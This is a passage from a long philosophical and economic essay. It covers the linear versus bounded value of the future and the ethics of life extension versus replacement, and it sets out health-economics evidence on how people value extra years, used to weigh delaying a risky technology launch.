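Moorhouse and MacAskill ask more broadly how the best achievable value grows with the resources people control. On a linear view, twice the resources, used equally well, produce twice the value. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so on this view an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of the possible value.

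On a linear view, a 0.001% chance of a nearly ideal future across all the galaxies, with extinction otherwise, is much better than a guarantee of a lasting society of a hundred billion wonderfully happy and free people who stay in our solar system. Many people find this fanatical, and a bounded view avoids this conclusion. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) defines one such view, bounded total utilitarianism, which adds up everyone's well-being and then applies a curve with a ceiling to the sum.

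But a ceiling creates the opposite problem. With K = 100 billion, a future of a trillion more lives is so close to the ceiling that people should refuse to take a 1-in-20,000 risk of immediate extinction for a larger future, no matter how large. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas (2024) showed in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* that this dilemma is hard to escape. Suppose someone starts with a sure prize and can repeatedly make the prize ten times as large by multiplying her chance of winning by 0.999. Each swap looks worthwhile, but after 10,000 of them her chance of winning anything is about 1 in 22,000. To avoid this, she must either refuse a prize ten times as large at some point because of a tiny increase in risk, or deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

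Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that a ceiling on value makes much difference in practice. If the ceiling applies to the value of the whole universe, which probably contains many other civilisations, humanity can change the total only slightly. Any smooth curve is nearly straight over a small enough range, so they conclude that value is practically linear in what humanity does.

That conclusion depends on the shape of the curve. With K(1 − exp(−n/K)), a larger background population multiplies the value of every future by the same factor, so a future of 10^16 people remains barely better than one of a trillion. With K · n/(n + K), which has the same ceiling, a background of 10^20 people makes the larger future almost 10,000 times as good as the smaller one. The result depends on whether humanity's contribution is small compared with the range over which the curve bends, and that range need not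 grow with the universe.

The ceiling could instead apply only to the difference that humanity makes. The main difficulty is then suffering, because a limit on how bad the world can be is implausible. Ten times as many people in agony seems much worse. But if good has a limit and bad has none, even a tiny chance of a vast and terrible future could outweigh everything good. *Beyond Existential Risk* puts the number of accessible star systems at about 10^22. If one happy solar system is already close to the ceiling, a chance of little more than 1 in 10^22 that all these systems become as bad as possible would make human survival bad in expectation, so the view could favour extinction.

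Reducing extinction risk doesn't always come first on a linear view either. In an example from *Beyond Existential Risk*, a strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero, but make the future 5% worse for as long as it lasted. Under Bostrom's maxim, "Minimize existential risk!", the government is the better choice if a 5% loss is too small to count as an existential catastrophe. On a linear view it is the worse choice, because the expected loss is about five times the gain. By the same reasoning, the value of a delay depends partly on whether people use the time to make the future better as well as safer.

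Someone who is unsure whether value is linear or bounded needs a way to compare the two views. She could assume that the gap between extinction and the best possible future is equally large on both. Moorhouse and MacAskill object to this assumption because of what it would have required in the 1920s, when astronomers discovered that the universe was over a billion times larger than they had thought. She would have had to cut the weight she gave the linear view in choices with known effects to less than a billionth of what it had been. They find other methods of comparison more plausible, and on those methods more is at stake in human survival under the linear view than under the bounded views they consider. They draw no firm conclusion from this, but it suggests that even someone who leans towards a bounded view should give the astronomical numbers some weight.

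## New lives instead of longer ones

If a year of life is worth less to someone who has already had many, it may do more good to give it to a new person. The philosopher Peter Singer considered this possibility in *Research into Aging* (1991) by imagining a drug that slows ageing from middle age and extends the average life from 75 years to 150. People would spend the extra years in about the health of today's sixty- or seventy-year-olds, and might enjoy them a little less. Resources are limited, so only half as many people could be born over time.

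Reason's *Radical Life Extension and the Problem of Malthusian Hells* gives the philosopher Russell Blackford's calculation. Without the anti-aging drug, 2 billion people live for 75 years at a happiness of 5 out of 10, for a total of 750 billion happiness-years. With it, 1 billion people live for 150 years at an average of 4.5, which totals 675 billion. Each person is much better off with the drug (675 happiness-years instead of 375), but the total is 10% lower. Singer concluded, as Blackford quoted him in *Double your life span* (2007), that "we should recommend against any further development of the anti-aging drug."

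The totals in Singer's example would be equal if the later years were as happy as the earlier ones, or if births fell by 44% instead of 50%. Walker (2007), in *Superlongevity and utilitarianism*, argues that the later years of life are on average the happiest and that happier people would be more likely to take the drug. The research he relies on covers lives of ordinary length, so it is weak evidence about a person's 130th year, but even a small rise in happiness would reverse Singer's result.

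Blackford accepts Singer's numbers but rejects his test. Writing for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET, 2009), he argues that a benevolent person would want whoever comes to exist to have the best possible life, and wouldn't try to maximise happiness-years. He imagines a god who can create either 1 billion people with a happiness of 6 or 6 billion with a happiness of 1.5. The larger world has 50% more total happiness, but he thinks a benevolent god would create the smaller one. This is an objection to the total view, and it applies however long people live. If Blackford wants the average life to be as good as possible, he also faces the Adam and Eve objection to the average view.

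Singer later wrote more favourably about longer lives. In *Do we really want to live to be 1000 years*, Singer (2012) suggested that one reason to prefer fewer people with longer lives is that people who never exist cannot know what they are missing. He also thought that even a small chance of success made anti-ageing research a better bet than some areas of medicine that get more funding.

### Dividing a fixed stock of years

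Gregory Lewis, in *How much life does a man need*, turns Singer's example into a general argument. The universe can support only a finite amount of life, because matter and energy will run out however good technology becomes. Lewis thinks we should care about how much welfare lives contain and how it is spread, but not about which people get it. He gives the value of a world as

V = G(f₁) + G(f₂) + … + G(f_N),

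where f is the welfare in each person's whole life and G rises ever more slowly. The first units of welfare in a life therefore count the most. A new person starts from zero, so a given stretch of good life does more good as a new life than as an addition to a life that has already gone well. Since long lives use up years that new people could have had, Lewis concludes that life extension is wrong. He has since moved to a tentatively favourable view of it.

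Suppose 1,400 years of life can go either to one person or to 35 people who live 40 years each. On the power curve, the 35 lives together are worth 35^γ times as much as the single long life.

| Curve | Value of 35 lives of 40 years, relative to one of 1,400 |
|---|---|
| Linear | 1.0 |
| Power, γ = 0.26 | 2.5 |
| Power, γ = 0.5 | 5.9 |
| Saturating, τ = 50 | 19 |

Mildly diminishing returns matter far more here than for the acceptable risk, which they lowered only from 97% to 93% at γ = 0.26. They would also be reason enough to reject Singer's drug even if people stayed just as happy, because two lives of 75 years are worth 20% more than one of 150.

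Lewis also defends his conclusion with an "existence lottery". Ten possible people must agree on a rule before they know which of them will exist. They can choose a rule under which one person lives for 700 years and the other nine never exist, or one under which all ten live for 70 years. Lewis expects them to choose the guaranteed 70 years. But, as with Bostrom's coin flip, they might choose this only because they dislike gambling. The example also counts never existing as a loss, though people who never exist aren't there to lose anything. Lewis replies that a guardian angel who cared only about a possible person would choose a good life for her over no life.

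### A moral weighting or a fading benefit

The curve G doesn't describe how good a year is for the person who lives it. Someone could think that a woman's 1,400th year will be as good for her as her 20th and still give priority to a person who would otherwise have no years. Lewis separately claims that later years add less to a life, because people tend to do what they value most first.

Thirty-five lives of 40 years are worth 5.9 times as much as one of 1,400 if welfare rises in proportion to years and G is a square root, or if welfare rises with the square root of years and G is linear. If both have diminishing returns, the effects compound. With γ = 0.26 for the person's own welfare and a square root for G, the 35 lives are worth 9.4 times as much.

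The two claims face different objections, however. Evidence that people can enjoy music and friendship for centuries would count against the claim that later years fade, but not against the moral weighting. Someone who accepts that later years fade can still deny that a possible person has any claim to priority. We usually give priority to people who would otherwise be badly off, and a person who is never born isn't badly off. Lewis's main argument doesn't depend on her being badly off, because it only ranks worlds by the lives they contain, but the fact that she isn't weakens the appeal to fairness that makes prioritarianism attractive.

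### How long a life would be best

If two lives of 40 years are better than one of 80, then four of 20 are better still, and eight of 10 better than that. Lewis calls this "Logan's sprint", after *Logan's Run*, a story in which the authorities kill everyone at a set age. At the limit, the best use of the stock would be billions of lives that each last microseconds.

A stock of S years provides S/L lives of L years, each worth u(L), for a total value of S · u(L)/L. The best lifespan is therefore the one with the highest value per year, u(L)/L. On a power curve with γ between 0 and 1, the value per year is L^(−γ), which rises without limit as L shrinks. On the saturating curve, it also rises as L shrinks but approaches a limit, so both curves favour the shortest possible lives.

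Lewis escapes by pointing out that childhood is partly an investment. Romantic love, parenthood and the appreciation of art come later, so a life has to last for some time before it contains much of what makes life good. To put this in numbers, let L0 be the length at which a life is only just worth adding, and let the value of a life be ln(L/L0). The value per year is then

ln(L/L0)/L,

and its derivative is [1 − ln(L/L0)]/L². This is zero when ln(L/L0) = 1, so the best lifespan is e · L0, or about 2.7 times L0. At that length, one more year adds exactly as much to an existing life as an average year does in a new one.

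A power curve that is also zero at L0 gives a life of length L the value L^(1−γ) − L0^(1−γ). The best lifespan is then L0 · γ^(−1/(1−γ)), which is four times L0 at γ = 0.5 and about 6.2 times L0 at γ = 0.26.

| Life is only just worth adding at | Best lifespan, logarithmic | Best lifespan, γ = 0.5 | Best lifespan, γ = 0.26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 27 | 40 | 62 |
| 20 years | 54 | 80 | 123 |
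| 30 years | 82 | 120 | 185 |

So diminishing returns don't always favour lives as short as ours. With L0 = 20 and γ = 0.26, lives of 70 years and lives of about 260 years produce equal value from the same stock, and any length in between produces more. Lives of 1,400 years produce 27% less value than lives of 70 years, or 83% less on the logarithmic curve.

Lewis thinks the best lifespan is shorter than our present one, perhaps 50 to 60 years. He bases this on which existence lotteries he would enter. He might take a one-in-three chance of 60 years over a certain 20, but he would rather have a certain 40 than an even chance of 80. On the logarithmic curve, these answers put L0 between about 12 and 20 years and the best lifespan between 31 and 54. Lewis warns that such thought experiments are open to many biases, but he still suggests that medicine for older patients should aim at comfort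 and treat longer life as an unwanted side effect. He even raises the idea of using public money to promote smoking, alcohol and fatty foods.

His point about childhood can also favour longer lives, because every new person has to go through it. In Singer's example, suppose adults have a happiness of 5 until they are 75, but the first 20 years of life are worth less than 1.25 a year. A second 75 years at a happiness of 4 then adds more than a new 75-year life would. More generally, if the value of later years settles above the average for the life so far, each extra year raises the average and no finite lifespan is best. Most people would probably rate childhood higher than 1.25, but Lewis needs it to be worth a good deal less than adulthood to avoid Logan's sprint.

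### Is the person who dies harmed?

Many people think it better to lengthen a happy life than to replace it with a new one, even if the total welfare is the same. In *Life Extension versus Replacement*, Gustaf Arrhenius (2008) looks for a theory that supports this view. In his main example, either 5 billion people live for 100 years and are then replaced by another 5 billion who do the same, or the original 5 billion live for 200 years. Every year is equally good, so on the total view the outcomes are equally good.

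The philosopher John Broome's critical-level view subtracts a fixed positive amount, k, for every person. This favours longer lives over twice as many shorter ones, because k is subtracted half as many times. Diminishing returns favour the shorter lives, so the result depends on the size of k. At γ = 0.26, 200-year lives are better than twice as many 100-year lives if k is at least the value of a 22-year life. For 1,000-year lives to be better than twice as many 500-year lives, k would have to be at least the value of a 112-year life.

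Arrhenius rejects the critical-level view because it implies that adding people whose lives are full of suffering can be better than adding a larger number whose lives are good but fall below the critical level k. The threshold L0 in the earlier calculation has the same implication if lives shorter than L0 count as negative. If they count as zero instead, the best lifespan is unchanged and the implication disappears, but a happy ten-year life then adds nothing, which is hard to believe.

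Arrhenius thinks a more promising idea is that an outcome is worse if people in it are worse off than they could have been. He calls this comparative harm. The original 5 billion people are harmed if they die at 100 when they could have lived to 200. But if they live to 200, the people who are never born are not harmed, because a person has to exist in both outcomes to be worse off in one of them.

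How much this helps depends on the weight we give to the harm. Suppose each unit of harm cancels one unit of welfare, and γ = 0.26. Then one life of 200 years is better than two of 100, because the harm outweighs the advantage of a fresh start. In Lewis's choice, ten lives of 70 years are almost exactly as good as one of 700. But 35 lives of 40 years are still 1.6 times as good as one of 1,400.

Arrhenius shows that enough new people can always outweigh the harm. Ten people with a welfare of 10 each have a total welfare of 100. If their welfare falls to 1 each, the harm is 90. But adding 200 new people with a welfare of 1 each brings the total to 210, so the outcome scores 210 − 90 = 120 and counts as better than the original 100. Giving harm absolute priority would prevent this, but then a pinprick to one existing person could outweigh the difference between wonderful and barely tolerable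 lives for a vast number of future people. Arrhenius finds no acceptable way out of this dilemma.

In a stranger case from Lewis, we can either leave Ann with a welfare of 10, or raise her to 11 and create three more people, one with a welfare of 10 and two with a welfare of 1. If there are three versions of the second option, each with a different lucky person, the two unlucky people in each version could have had 10 instead of 1. Each version therefore scores 23 for welfare minus 18 for harm, or 5. Leaving Ann alone scores 10 minus 1, or 9, because she could have had 11. So under the theory we should leave her alone, although the alternative is better for her and creates only people with good lives. If only two of the three versions are available, the theory implies that we should raise Ann's welfare and create the three people.

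Measuring harm against a person's average welfare across the options, instead of her best outcome, avoids this result. But Lewis shows that, under the theory, it may then be better to create one more person with a welfare of 1 even if doing so lowers someone else's welfare by 90.

These cases count against Arrhenius's formula more than against the idea behind it. A supporter could count harm only to people who will exist whatever we choose. Lewis objects that comparing outcomes two at a time can then form a cycle. For example, the first outcome has Ann at 10 and Bob at 5, the second has Bob at 6 and Cat at 1, the third has Cat at 2 and Ann at 1, and the fourth has Ann at 2 and Bob at 1. Each outcome after the first is better than the previous one for the only person who exists in both, yet the last is far worse for Ann and Bob than the first. Masny (2025), in *Extension and replacement*,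 agrees that a fully compelling case for extension is hard to find in the literature, and proposes a new account that also covers animals and humanity as a whole.

### Must longer lives prevent births?

The argument for replacement fails if the new people would be born anyway. Kuruc and Manley, in *The ethics, economics, and demographics of delaying aging*, consider a treatment that adds 20 healthy years to everyone's life. They expect the same number of people to live, but for longer, which would make the population about 25% larger. The United Nations projects that the population will peak by 2086 and then decline. If everyone took the treatment from 2050, the peak would move only to around 2100.

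They also expect the larger population to be richer, because a bigger share of people would be working and more people would produce more ideas for everyone to use. They estimate these gains at more than 50% of income per person, a figure that depends on economic models of how population affects growth. Their ethical point, which doesn't depend on those models, is that adding years to existing lives without changing who is born is good on the total, average, critical-level and person-affecting views.

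Lewis concedes that one person who lives an extra century might displace nobody, but expects displacement if many people do. How much displacement the case for extension can withstand depends on how quickly the value of extra years diminishes. Extending one life from 70 years to 1,400 uses 1,330 years, enough for 19 more lives of 70 years.

| Curve | Extension is better if it prevents fewer than |
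|---|---|
| Linear | 19 lives |
| Power, γ = 0.26 | 8.2 lives |
| Power, γ = 0.5 | 3.5 lives |
| Saturating, τ = 50 | 0.33 lives |

On the saturating curve, extension is wrong if it prevents even one birth for every three people who live to 1,400. On the mild power curve, extension is still better unless it prevents the births of more than 40% of the people who could have lived those years instead.

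Kuruc and Manley's case is strong for the next century, because a shrinking population leaves room for people who live longer. It is weaker for lives of 1,400 years. If people lived that long and 62 million were born each year, the same number as now die, the population would eventually reach 87 billion. Humanity would then need fewer births or much more room. Kuruc and Manley accept that this could happen in the distant future, and suggest that people who choose not to age might have to compensate others for the burden they impose.

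People could also keep having children and put up with the crowding. According to Reason, the philosopher John Davis defends life extension even in that case, by adding up the years for which people would get what they prefer. If 17 people in a hundred want 500 extra years each, they have 8,500 years at stake, slightly more than the 8,300 of the other 83, who would each live for 100 years. Diminishing returns reverse this comparison. At γ = 0.26, extending a life from 100 years to 600 is worth 2.8 lives of 100 years instead of five, so the 17 people have the equivalent of 47 such lives at stake, fewer than the other group's 83.

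### What replacement does to the cost of waiting

In Bostrom's model, delay is harmful because 62 million people a year die who might have lived for centuries. If longer lives displace births one for one, the total view doesn't count these deaths as a loss, because they make room for new people who will be there to benefit from a later launch. If there is room for 8 billion people at a time, they live a total of 8 billion years every year, whether or not the launch has happened.

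With diminishing returns, waiting can even be an improvement. At γ = 0.26, a year in a 73-year life adds 2.2 times as much value as a year in a 1,400-year life. On this view, there would be no reason to launch, even at no risk, unless the technology more than doubled the quality of life, made room for more people or protected humanity from other dangers.

Suppose that a successful launch doubles the quality of life, that every year counts equally and that humanity has room for 8 billion people for another 1,000 years. If the risk is 50% today and falls by 10% a year, the best wait is about 44 years, by which time the risk has fallen to 0.5%. If only people now alive count, the best wait is about 9 years under the same assumptions and Bostrom's death rates.

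Counting comparative harm restores part of the case against delay. If the launch would have succeeded, the 62 million people who die during a year of waiting lose about 87 billion years of life in total, nearly eleven times the combined years that everyone alive lives in that year. A failed launch would also harm present people, so anyone who counts these harms has to weigh deaths from delay against deaths from catastrophe, as Bostrom does, and then add the value of new lives.

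Delay is also worse if longer lives don't displace births, because the people who die while waiting could have lived alongside the new people. On the total view, the 87 billion lost years are then a real loss. But new people also increase the loss from extinction. If 62 million people were born each year for 1,000 years, and each could live for 1,400, a year's delay would be as bad as raising the risk of extinction by about 0.09 percentage points. The figure is 0.75 percentage points when only the deaths of people now alive count.

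## What is known about how people value extra years

All these comparisons depend on how quickly extra years lose value. Health economists have been measuring this since the 1970s, and Bostrom took his power curve from their work. He sets its exponent, 1 − γ, at 0.74 and also tries 0.65 and 0.85. He cites two Spanish studies in which people valued later years somewhat less than earlier ones. But participants in these studies considered survival of at most 55 years, and the fitted curves cover a much shorter range.

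### From an answer to a curve

Researchers mostly use three kinds of question. In a standard gamble, a person chooses between a certain outcome and a gamble that gives her either something better or death, and the interviewer changes the odds until she finds the two options equally good. In a certainty-equivalent question, the interviewer keeps the odds fixed and instead changes the number of years she would get for certain. In a time trade-off, which involves no gamble, she says how many years in full health would be as good as a longer time in poor health.

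Stiggelbout and colleagues put a certainty-equivalent question to testicular cancer patients in 1994. The median patient thought 4 healthy years for certain were as good as an even chance of 10 healthy years or death. Someone who counted every year equally and didn't mind gambling would have asked for 5. On a power curve with exponent a, the patient's two options are equal when

4^a = ½ · 10^a, so a = ln 0.5 / ln 0.4 ≈ 0.76.

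That is very close to Bostrom's middle setting. But other assumptions fit the same answer exactly, and they give very different acceptable risks for the 33-year-old who expects 40 more years and could gain 1,400.

| Assumption | Value that fits the answer | Acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|
| Power curve | Exponent 0.76 | 93% |
| Saturating curve | τ = 12 years | 4% |
| Every year equal, plus a bonus for not dying at once | Bonus worth 2 years | 97% |

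People may place extra value on avoiding immediate death. McNeil, Weichselbaum and Pauker (1978), in *Fallacy of the Five-Year Survival in Lung Cancer*, interviewed patients who could choose between surgery and radiotherapy. Surgery may offer better survival after five years, but some patients die from the operation. For several of those interviewed, radiotherapy looked like the better choice because they were so averse to the risk of immediate death. *The Clinical Utility of Utility Assessment* raises the possibility that using "dying immediately" as the bad outcome distorts the whole utility curve, and that people would seem less averse to risk if the bad outcome were death in a week. In later work, McNeil and colleagues used death within a few months instead.

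If dread of sudden death explains the answers, the answers are not evidence that later years are worth less. The dread is still relevant to the choice, because a failed launch would also kill people suddenly. But a bonus of two years makes little difference when 1,400 are at stake.

Bleichrodt and Pinto (2005) give another explanation in *The Validity of QALYs Under Non-Expected Utility*. People often don't weight outcomes by their probabilities. If the patient treats a 50% chance of the better outcome as if it were 40%, the gamble is worth 0.4 · 10 = 4 years to her even if she values every year equally. Like Anna in the earlier example, she would dislike the gamble itself.

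### Separating the years from the gamble

Bleichrodt and Pinto designed their experiment so that these weights would cancel out. They individually interviewed 51 economics students in Barcelona. Each student imagined having symptoms that were equally likely to mean disease A or disease B, and had to choose a treatment before finding out which. The first treatment gave 55 healthy years if the disease was A and none if it was B. The second gave 45 years if it was A and some number of years if it was B, and the student chose the number that made the treatments equally good.

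The median answer was 2.3 years, so gaining 2.3 years with disease B made up for losing ten with disease A. The interviewer then improved the first treatment so that, with disease B, it gave the student's own answer instead of no years, and asked how many years the second treatment would now have to give. The median was 5.1. Both answers made up for losing the same ten years with disease A, so the step from 2.3 to 5.1 years is worth as much as the step from 0 to 2.3, however the student weights a 50% chance.

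Repeating this gave median answers of 2.3, 5.1, 8.2, 12.3, 17.3 and 22.6 years. The last step of 5.3 years had the same value as the first step of 2.3 years, so a year around the 20th was worth a little under half as much as one of the first two. The median exponent was 0.72. In a second experiment, 32 other students considered years with back pain or migraine, and the median exponents were 0.77 for back pain and 0.73 for migraine.

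This is good evidence for mildly diminishing returns over about two decades, at least among students. The students differed a good deal, though. For years in good health, 59% had diminishing returns, but 27% valued each year about equally. On a power curve, such differences hardly affect the acceptable risk, which is 88% for an exponent one standard deviation below the average and 96% for an exponent one standard deviation above it.

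The students may also have doubted that they would stay healthy. Bleichrodt and Pinto think this is unlikely to explain the result, because the curve would then have bent more for good health than for back pain or migraine, and they report that it didn't. But the median exponent was lowest for good health, as this explanation predicts. The differences were not statistically significant, but the samples were too small to settle the matter. If the students did expect their health to decline, the true curve for healthy years bends less than the one they gave.

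The other study that Bostrom cites does not use gambles. In *A Test of the Predictive Validity of Non-linear QALY Models*, Abellán Perpiñán, Pinto Prades and colleagues surveyed the general population of Spain. In the survey, 977 people made time trade-offs for health problems lasting ten years. Another 300 people compared ten-year periods that differed only in the first year. One period began with a year with a given health problem, and the other began with a year split between full health and the worst health state on the scale. In both periods, the remaining nine years were healthy.

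The researchers looked for the curve that best predicted the second group's answers from the first group's. A straight line, which counts every year equally, gave significantly wrong predictions for 34 of 41 health problems. A power curve with an exponent of 0.65 did so for only 9. A saturating curve did only slightly better than the straight line. The published version by Abellán Perpiñán, Pinto Prades and colleagues (2006) gives the same exponent.

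Suppose someone thinks 7 healthy years are as good as 10 years with back pain. If every year counts equally, a year with back pain is worth 0.70 of a healthy one. With an exponent of 0.65, it is worth 0.79, because the three years given up are the last ones, and later years are worth less.

This study provides the best evidence for a power curve over a saturating one. It had far more participants than the student experiments, they were more typical of the population, and the questions involved no gambles. But it covered only ten years, and Abellán Perpiñán and colleagues call for a repeat with longer periods.

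Not all the evidence points to diminishing returns. Abellán Perpiñán and colleagues note that average exponents in earlier studies ranged from 0.74 to 1.03, and an exponent slightly above 1 means each year is worth slightly more than the last. They also report that Doctor and colleagues (2003) found considerable support for counting years equally, using a test that allows for more kinds of distorted choice than Bleichrodt and Pinto's. Neither Spanish study gives an average exponent as high as Bostrom's 0.85, though many students had higher ones.

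### From 23 years to 1,400

Bleichrodt and Pinto also fitted a saturating curve to each student's answers, and its fit did not differ significantly from the power curve's. For years in good health, the median saturating curve has a τ of about 22 years. The next table compares the two median curves with the median answers, on a scale where 22.6 years are worth 1.

| Further years | Value from the students' answers | Power curve, exponent 0.72 | Saturating curve, τ = 22 |
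|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| 5.1 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| 8.2 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| 12.3 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| 17.3 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| 22.6 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 40 | – | 1.51 | 1.30 |
| 1,400 | – | 19.5 | 1.54 |

The curves differ by at most 0.04 up to 22.6 years, but at 1,400 years one value is more than twelve times the other. The 33-year-old's acceptable risk is 92% on the power curve and 16% on the saturating curve, so almost all of the difference comes from the choice of formula rather than the students' answers.

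One part of the experiment involves longer lives. If students weight the two diseases equally, their first answer means the ten years between 45 and 55 are worth the same as the first 2.3 years, or 0.17 on this scale. The power curve predicts 0.26 and the saturating curve 0.07, so this is about halfway between them. If students instead give the better outcome a weight of 0.4, the value rises to 0.25, almost exactly what the power curve predicts. This slightly favours the power curve, but only if that weight is about right, and it covers only the first 55 years.

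A 20-year-old student would be about 43 after 22.6 more years and 75 after 55 more. Nobody in the experiment had to value a year beyond an ordinary lifespan. Applying the exponent to 1,400 years assumes that it stays the same over a range about 60 times as long as the one the researchers used to fit it.

People could be asked about the consequences of that assumption. Power curves are linked to constant proportional trade-offs, in which people give up the same share of their remaining life for a given improvement in health, however long that life is. The usual source for this link is Pliskin, Shepard and Weinstein (1980). Someone willing to give up one year in ten to be free of back pain would also be willing to give up 140 years in 1,400. Attema and Brouwer (2010), in *On the (not so) constant proportional trade-off in TTO*, describe the evidence for this pattern as mixed even for ordinary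 lengths of time.

The difference between the power curve and the saturating curve that fit Stiggelbout's median patient is even clearer with gambles. An even chance of 1,400 years or immediate death is worth 560 certain years on the power curve and 8.4 on the saturating curve. Asking people directly about this gamble would tell us more about the acceptable risk than another estimate of γ from short periods. The answers would be hypothetical and probably unreliable, but extending an estimate from 10 or 20 years to 1,400 also relies on imagination.

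None of these results shows that the value of life has a ceiling. The saturating curve has a ceiling built into its formula, and the students still gave substantial value to the last years they considered. The results support a ceiling only in that this curve fits about as well as the alternative. Bommier and Villeneuve's estimate from pay for dangerous jobs, with a τ of 9 to 13 years, is more direct evidence for fast saturation, but it has the weaknesses described earlier and does not directly measure how people value very long lives.

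### Counting impatience twice

A curve that bends may reflect impatience, even if the person thinks every year is equally good. If she discounts the future at a constant rate ρ, L further years are worth

∫₀ᴸ e^(−ρt) dt = (1 − e^(−ρL))/ρ.

This has the same shape as the saturating curve with τ = 1/ρ. So if every option starts today, we can't tell from her answers whether she values later years less because they come later or because she will have lived many years by then.

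The students' median saturating curves correspond to discount rates of about 4.6% a year for good health, 4.0% for migraine and 3.3% for back pain. Bleichrodt and Pinto find both explanations plausible, and suggest that a model with a constant discount rate may describe people's preferences well. Abellán Perpiñán and colleagues also say that their exponent combines impatience with diminishing returns, and that the two are hard to separate.

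Both teams fitted their exponents to undiscounted years, so the exponents already include any impatience the respondents had. Bostrom mostly applies his exponent to years he has discounted at 3%, which counts impatience twice.

The students' median answers give a rough idea of the size of the error. The exponent that best fits them is 0.72 without discounting, and about 0.88 if we first discount the years at 3%. The γ to use with a 3% discount is therefore about 0.12, close to Bostrom's low setting of 0.15 and less than half his middle setting of 0.26.

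For a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year, with life twice as good after a successful launch and a 3% discount rate, the best wait was 6.7 years without diminishing returns and 8.4 years with γ = 0.26. With γ = 0.12 it is 7.5 years, so about half of the extra delay that Bostrom attributes to diminishing returns in this case comes from the double counting.

The correction also has a modest effect on the choice between launching now and never launching. If quality of life stays the same, a 3% discount alone gives an acceptable risk of 44%. Adding an exponent of 0.74 lowers it to 35%, and 0.88 lowers it to 40%. Removing the discount and keeping 0.74 raises it to 93%. Whether to discount therefore matters much more than whether to correct the exponent.

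If Bostrom's 3% is an assumption about decision-makers and not a description of the people in these studies, he would need an exponent that measures diminishing returns alone, with the respondents' impatience taken out. If they were impatient at all, that exponent would be closer to 1 than the ones he uses.

Impatience can enter through the quality weights too. *Individual differences in the use of the response scale* points out that someone who cares less about distant years will give them up more readily in a time trade-off, which makes her present health look worse than she thinks it is. Discounting QALYs based on such answers may therefore count impatience twice. This is less of a problem for Bostrom, because he assumes that life after a successful launch is twice or ten times as good.

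### What very old patients would give up

Bostrom cites *Health Values of Hospitalized Patients 80 Years or Older* (1998) against the full-cup stance. Tsevat and colleagues used time trade-offs in interviews with 414 patients at four American academic medical centres. On average, the patients thought a year in their current health was as good as 9.7 months in excellent health, and 284 of them would give up no more than a month of that year for excellent health. Only 31% of all the patients rated their quality of life as excellent or very good, so at least 158 of those 284 gave theirs a lower rating.

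Patients varied widely around the average, since the remaining third must have been willing to give up a mean of at least five months. The Los Angeles Times' *Long Life Rates Over Health, Aged Say* reports that the researchers asked 300 surrogates, mostly spouses and adult children, and that 20% wrongly thought the patient would give up three months.

The patients' answers are evidence against a ceiling at seventy, but they are compatible with almost any milder view, because a time trade-off only compares a patient's remaining months with each other. If every month after 80 were worth only a tenth of a month at 40, a patient over 80 would still give the same answer, because the factor of ten would apply to both sides of the trade. A single year is also too short to reveal much curvature. Even on a saturating curve with τ = 20, the twelfth month is worth 96% as much as the first.

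Some patients may have disliked the idea of giving up any time. *Individual differences in the use of the response scale* notes that people often refuse to trade any life expectancy when the health problem is fairly mild. Their refusal shows that they value being alive, but it can't show whether the value of a longer life levels off.

Asking people whether they want to live to 120 has a different weakness. Each extra year adds some value on both the power curve and the saturating curve, so anyone with either curve should accept more healthy years if they give up nothing for them. A yes is therefore consistent with both mildly diminishing returns and near-saturation. A no would count against both curves, but only if respondents were told they would stay healthy, since otherwise they may be picturing forty years of frailty.

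## How much weight on future people reverses the verdict

The arguments for haste count only people now alive, while the arguments for patience usually count everyone who might ever live. Many people think future people matter, but less than people now alive. Giving each future person a weight w between 0 and 1 lets us find the value at which the verdict reverses. A weight of 0 is the person-affecting view, and 1 is the total view.

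### Counting in ordinary lives

The tables below compare extra years for present people with whole lives for future people, using the value of an ordinary 73-year life as the unit. Each curve starts at birth. The 33-year-old would live to 73 without the technology and to 1,433 with it.

| Curve | Extension from 73 to 1,433 years (E) | Her 40 remaining ordinary years (R) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 18.6 | 0.55 |
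| Power, γ = 0.26 | 8.1 | 0.44 |
| Saturating, τ = 40 | 0.19 | 0.33 |

On the linear curve, E is 1,360 years divided by 73, or about 18.6. On the saturating curve, the first 73 years already contain 84% of the value a life can have, so the other 1,360 years add only 0.16/0.84, or 0.19, times as much value as the first 73, and E is 0.19. Extending one present person's life is therefore worth as much as creating more than 18 ordinary lives on the linear curve, but less than a fifth as much as creating one on the saturating curve.

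### The break-even rule

Let F be the number of future lives per present person that extinction would prevent, and A the value of each. If a launch fails, each present person loses R + E, and the lost future lives add w · F · A per present person. If waiting a year cuts the risk of extinction by c, the expected gain per present person is c · (R + E + w · F · A).

The cost of waiting falls on the people who die during that year. On Bostrom's figures, they are about 0.76% of everyone alive; call this share d. Each of them misses the extension, which is worth E. They don't lose any ordinary years by waiting, because they would have died then without the technology anyway. So another year of delay pays if

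c > d · E/(R + E + w · F · A).

When w = 0, E/(R + E) is the acceptable risk from the now-or-never choice, which is 97% on the linear curve and 37% on the saturating one. A year's delay is then worthwhile only if it cuts the risk by at least that figure multiplied by the yearly death rate.

The rule assumes that the risk is small. People who die while waiting lose the extension only if the launch would have succeeded, so at a risk of 50% the required cut is half as large. The rule also leaves out discounting, better quality of life and any other danger to humanity during the wait. Future people lose nothing from delay itself, because the same number of them still live, just later. E describes a typical person, but most people who die in a given year are old. On the saturating curve, an 80-year-old would lose 0.16 of an ordinary life, slightly less than the 0.19 in the table.

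Bostrom's formula for the optimal delay uses the same balance. The version here covers only the next year, but it shows directly how future people change the result. The table gives the required cut in percentage points, assuming 100 future lives of ordinary length per present person. That is about 820 billion people, seven times as many as have ever been born.

| Curve | w = 0 | w = 0.01 | w = 0.1 | w = 1 |
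|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| Power, γ = 0.26 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.33 | 0.056 |
| Saturating, τ = 40 | 0.28 | 0.096 | 0.014 | 0.0015 |

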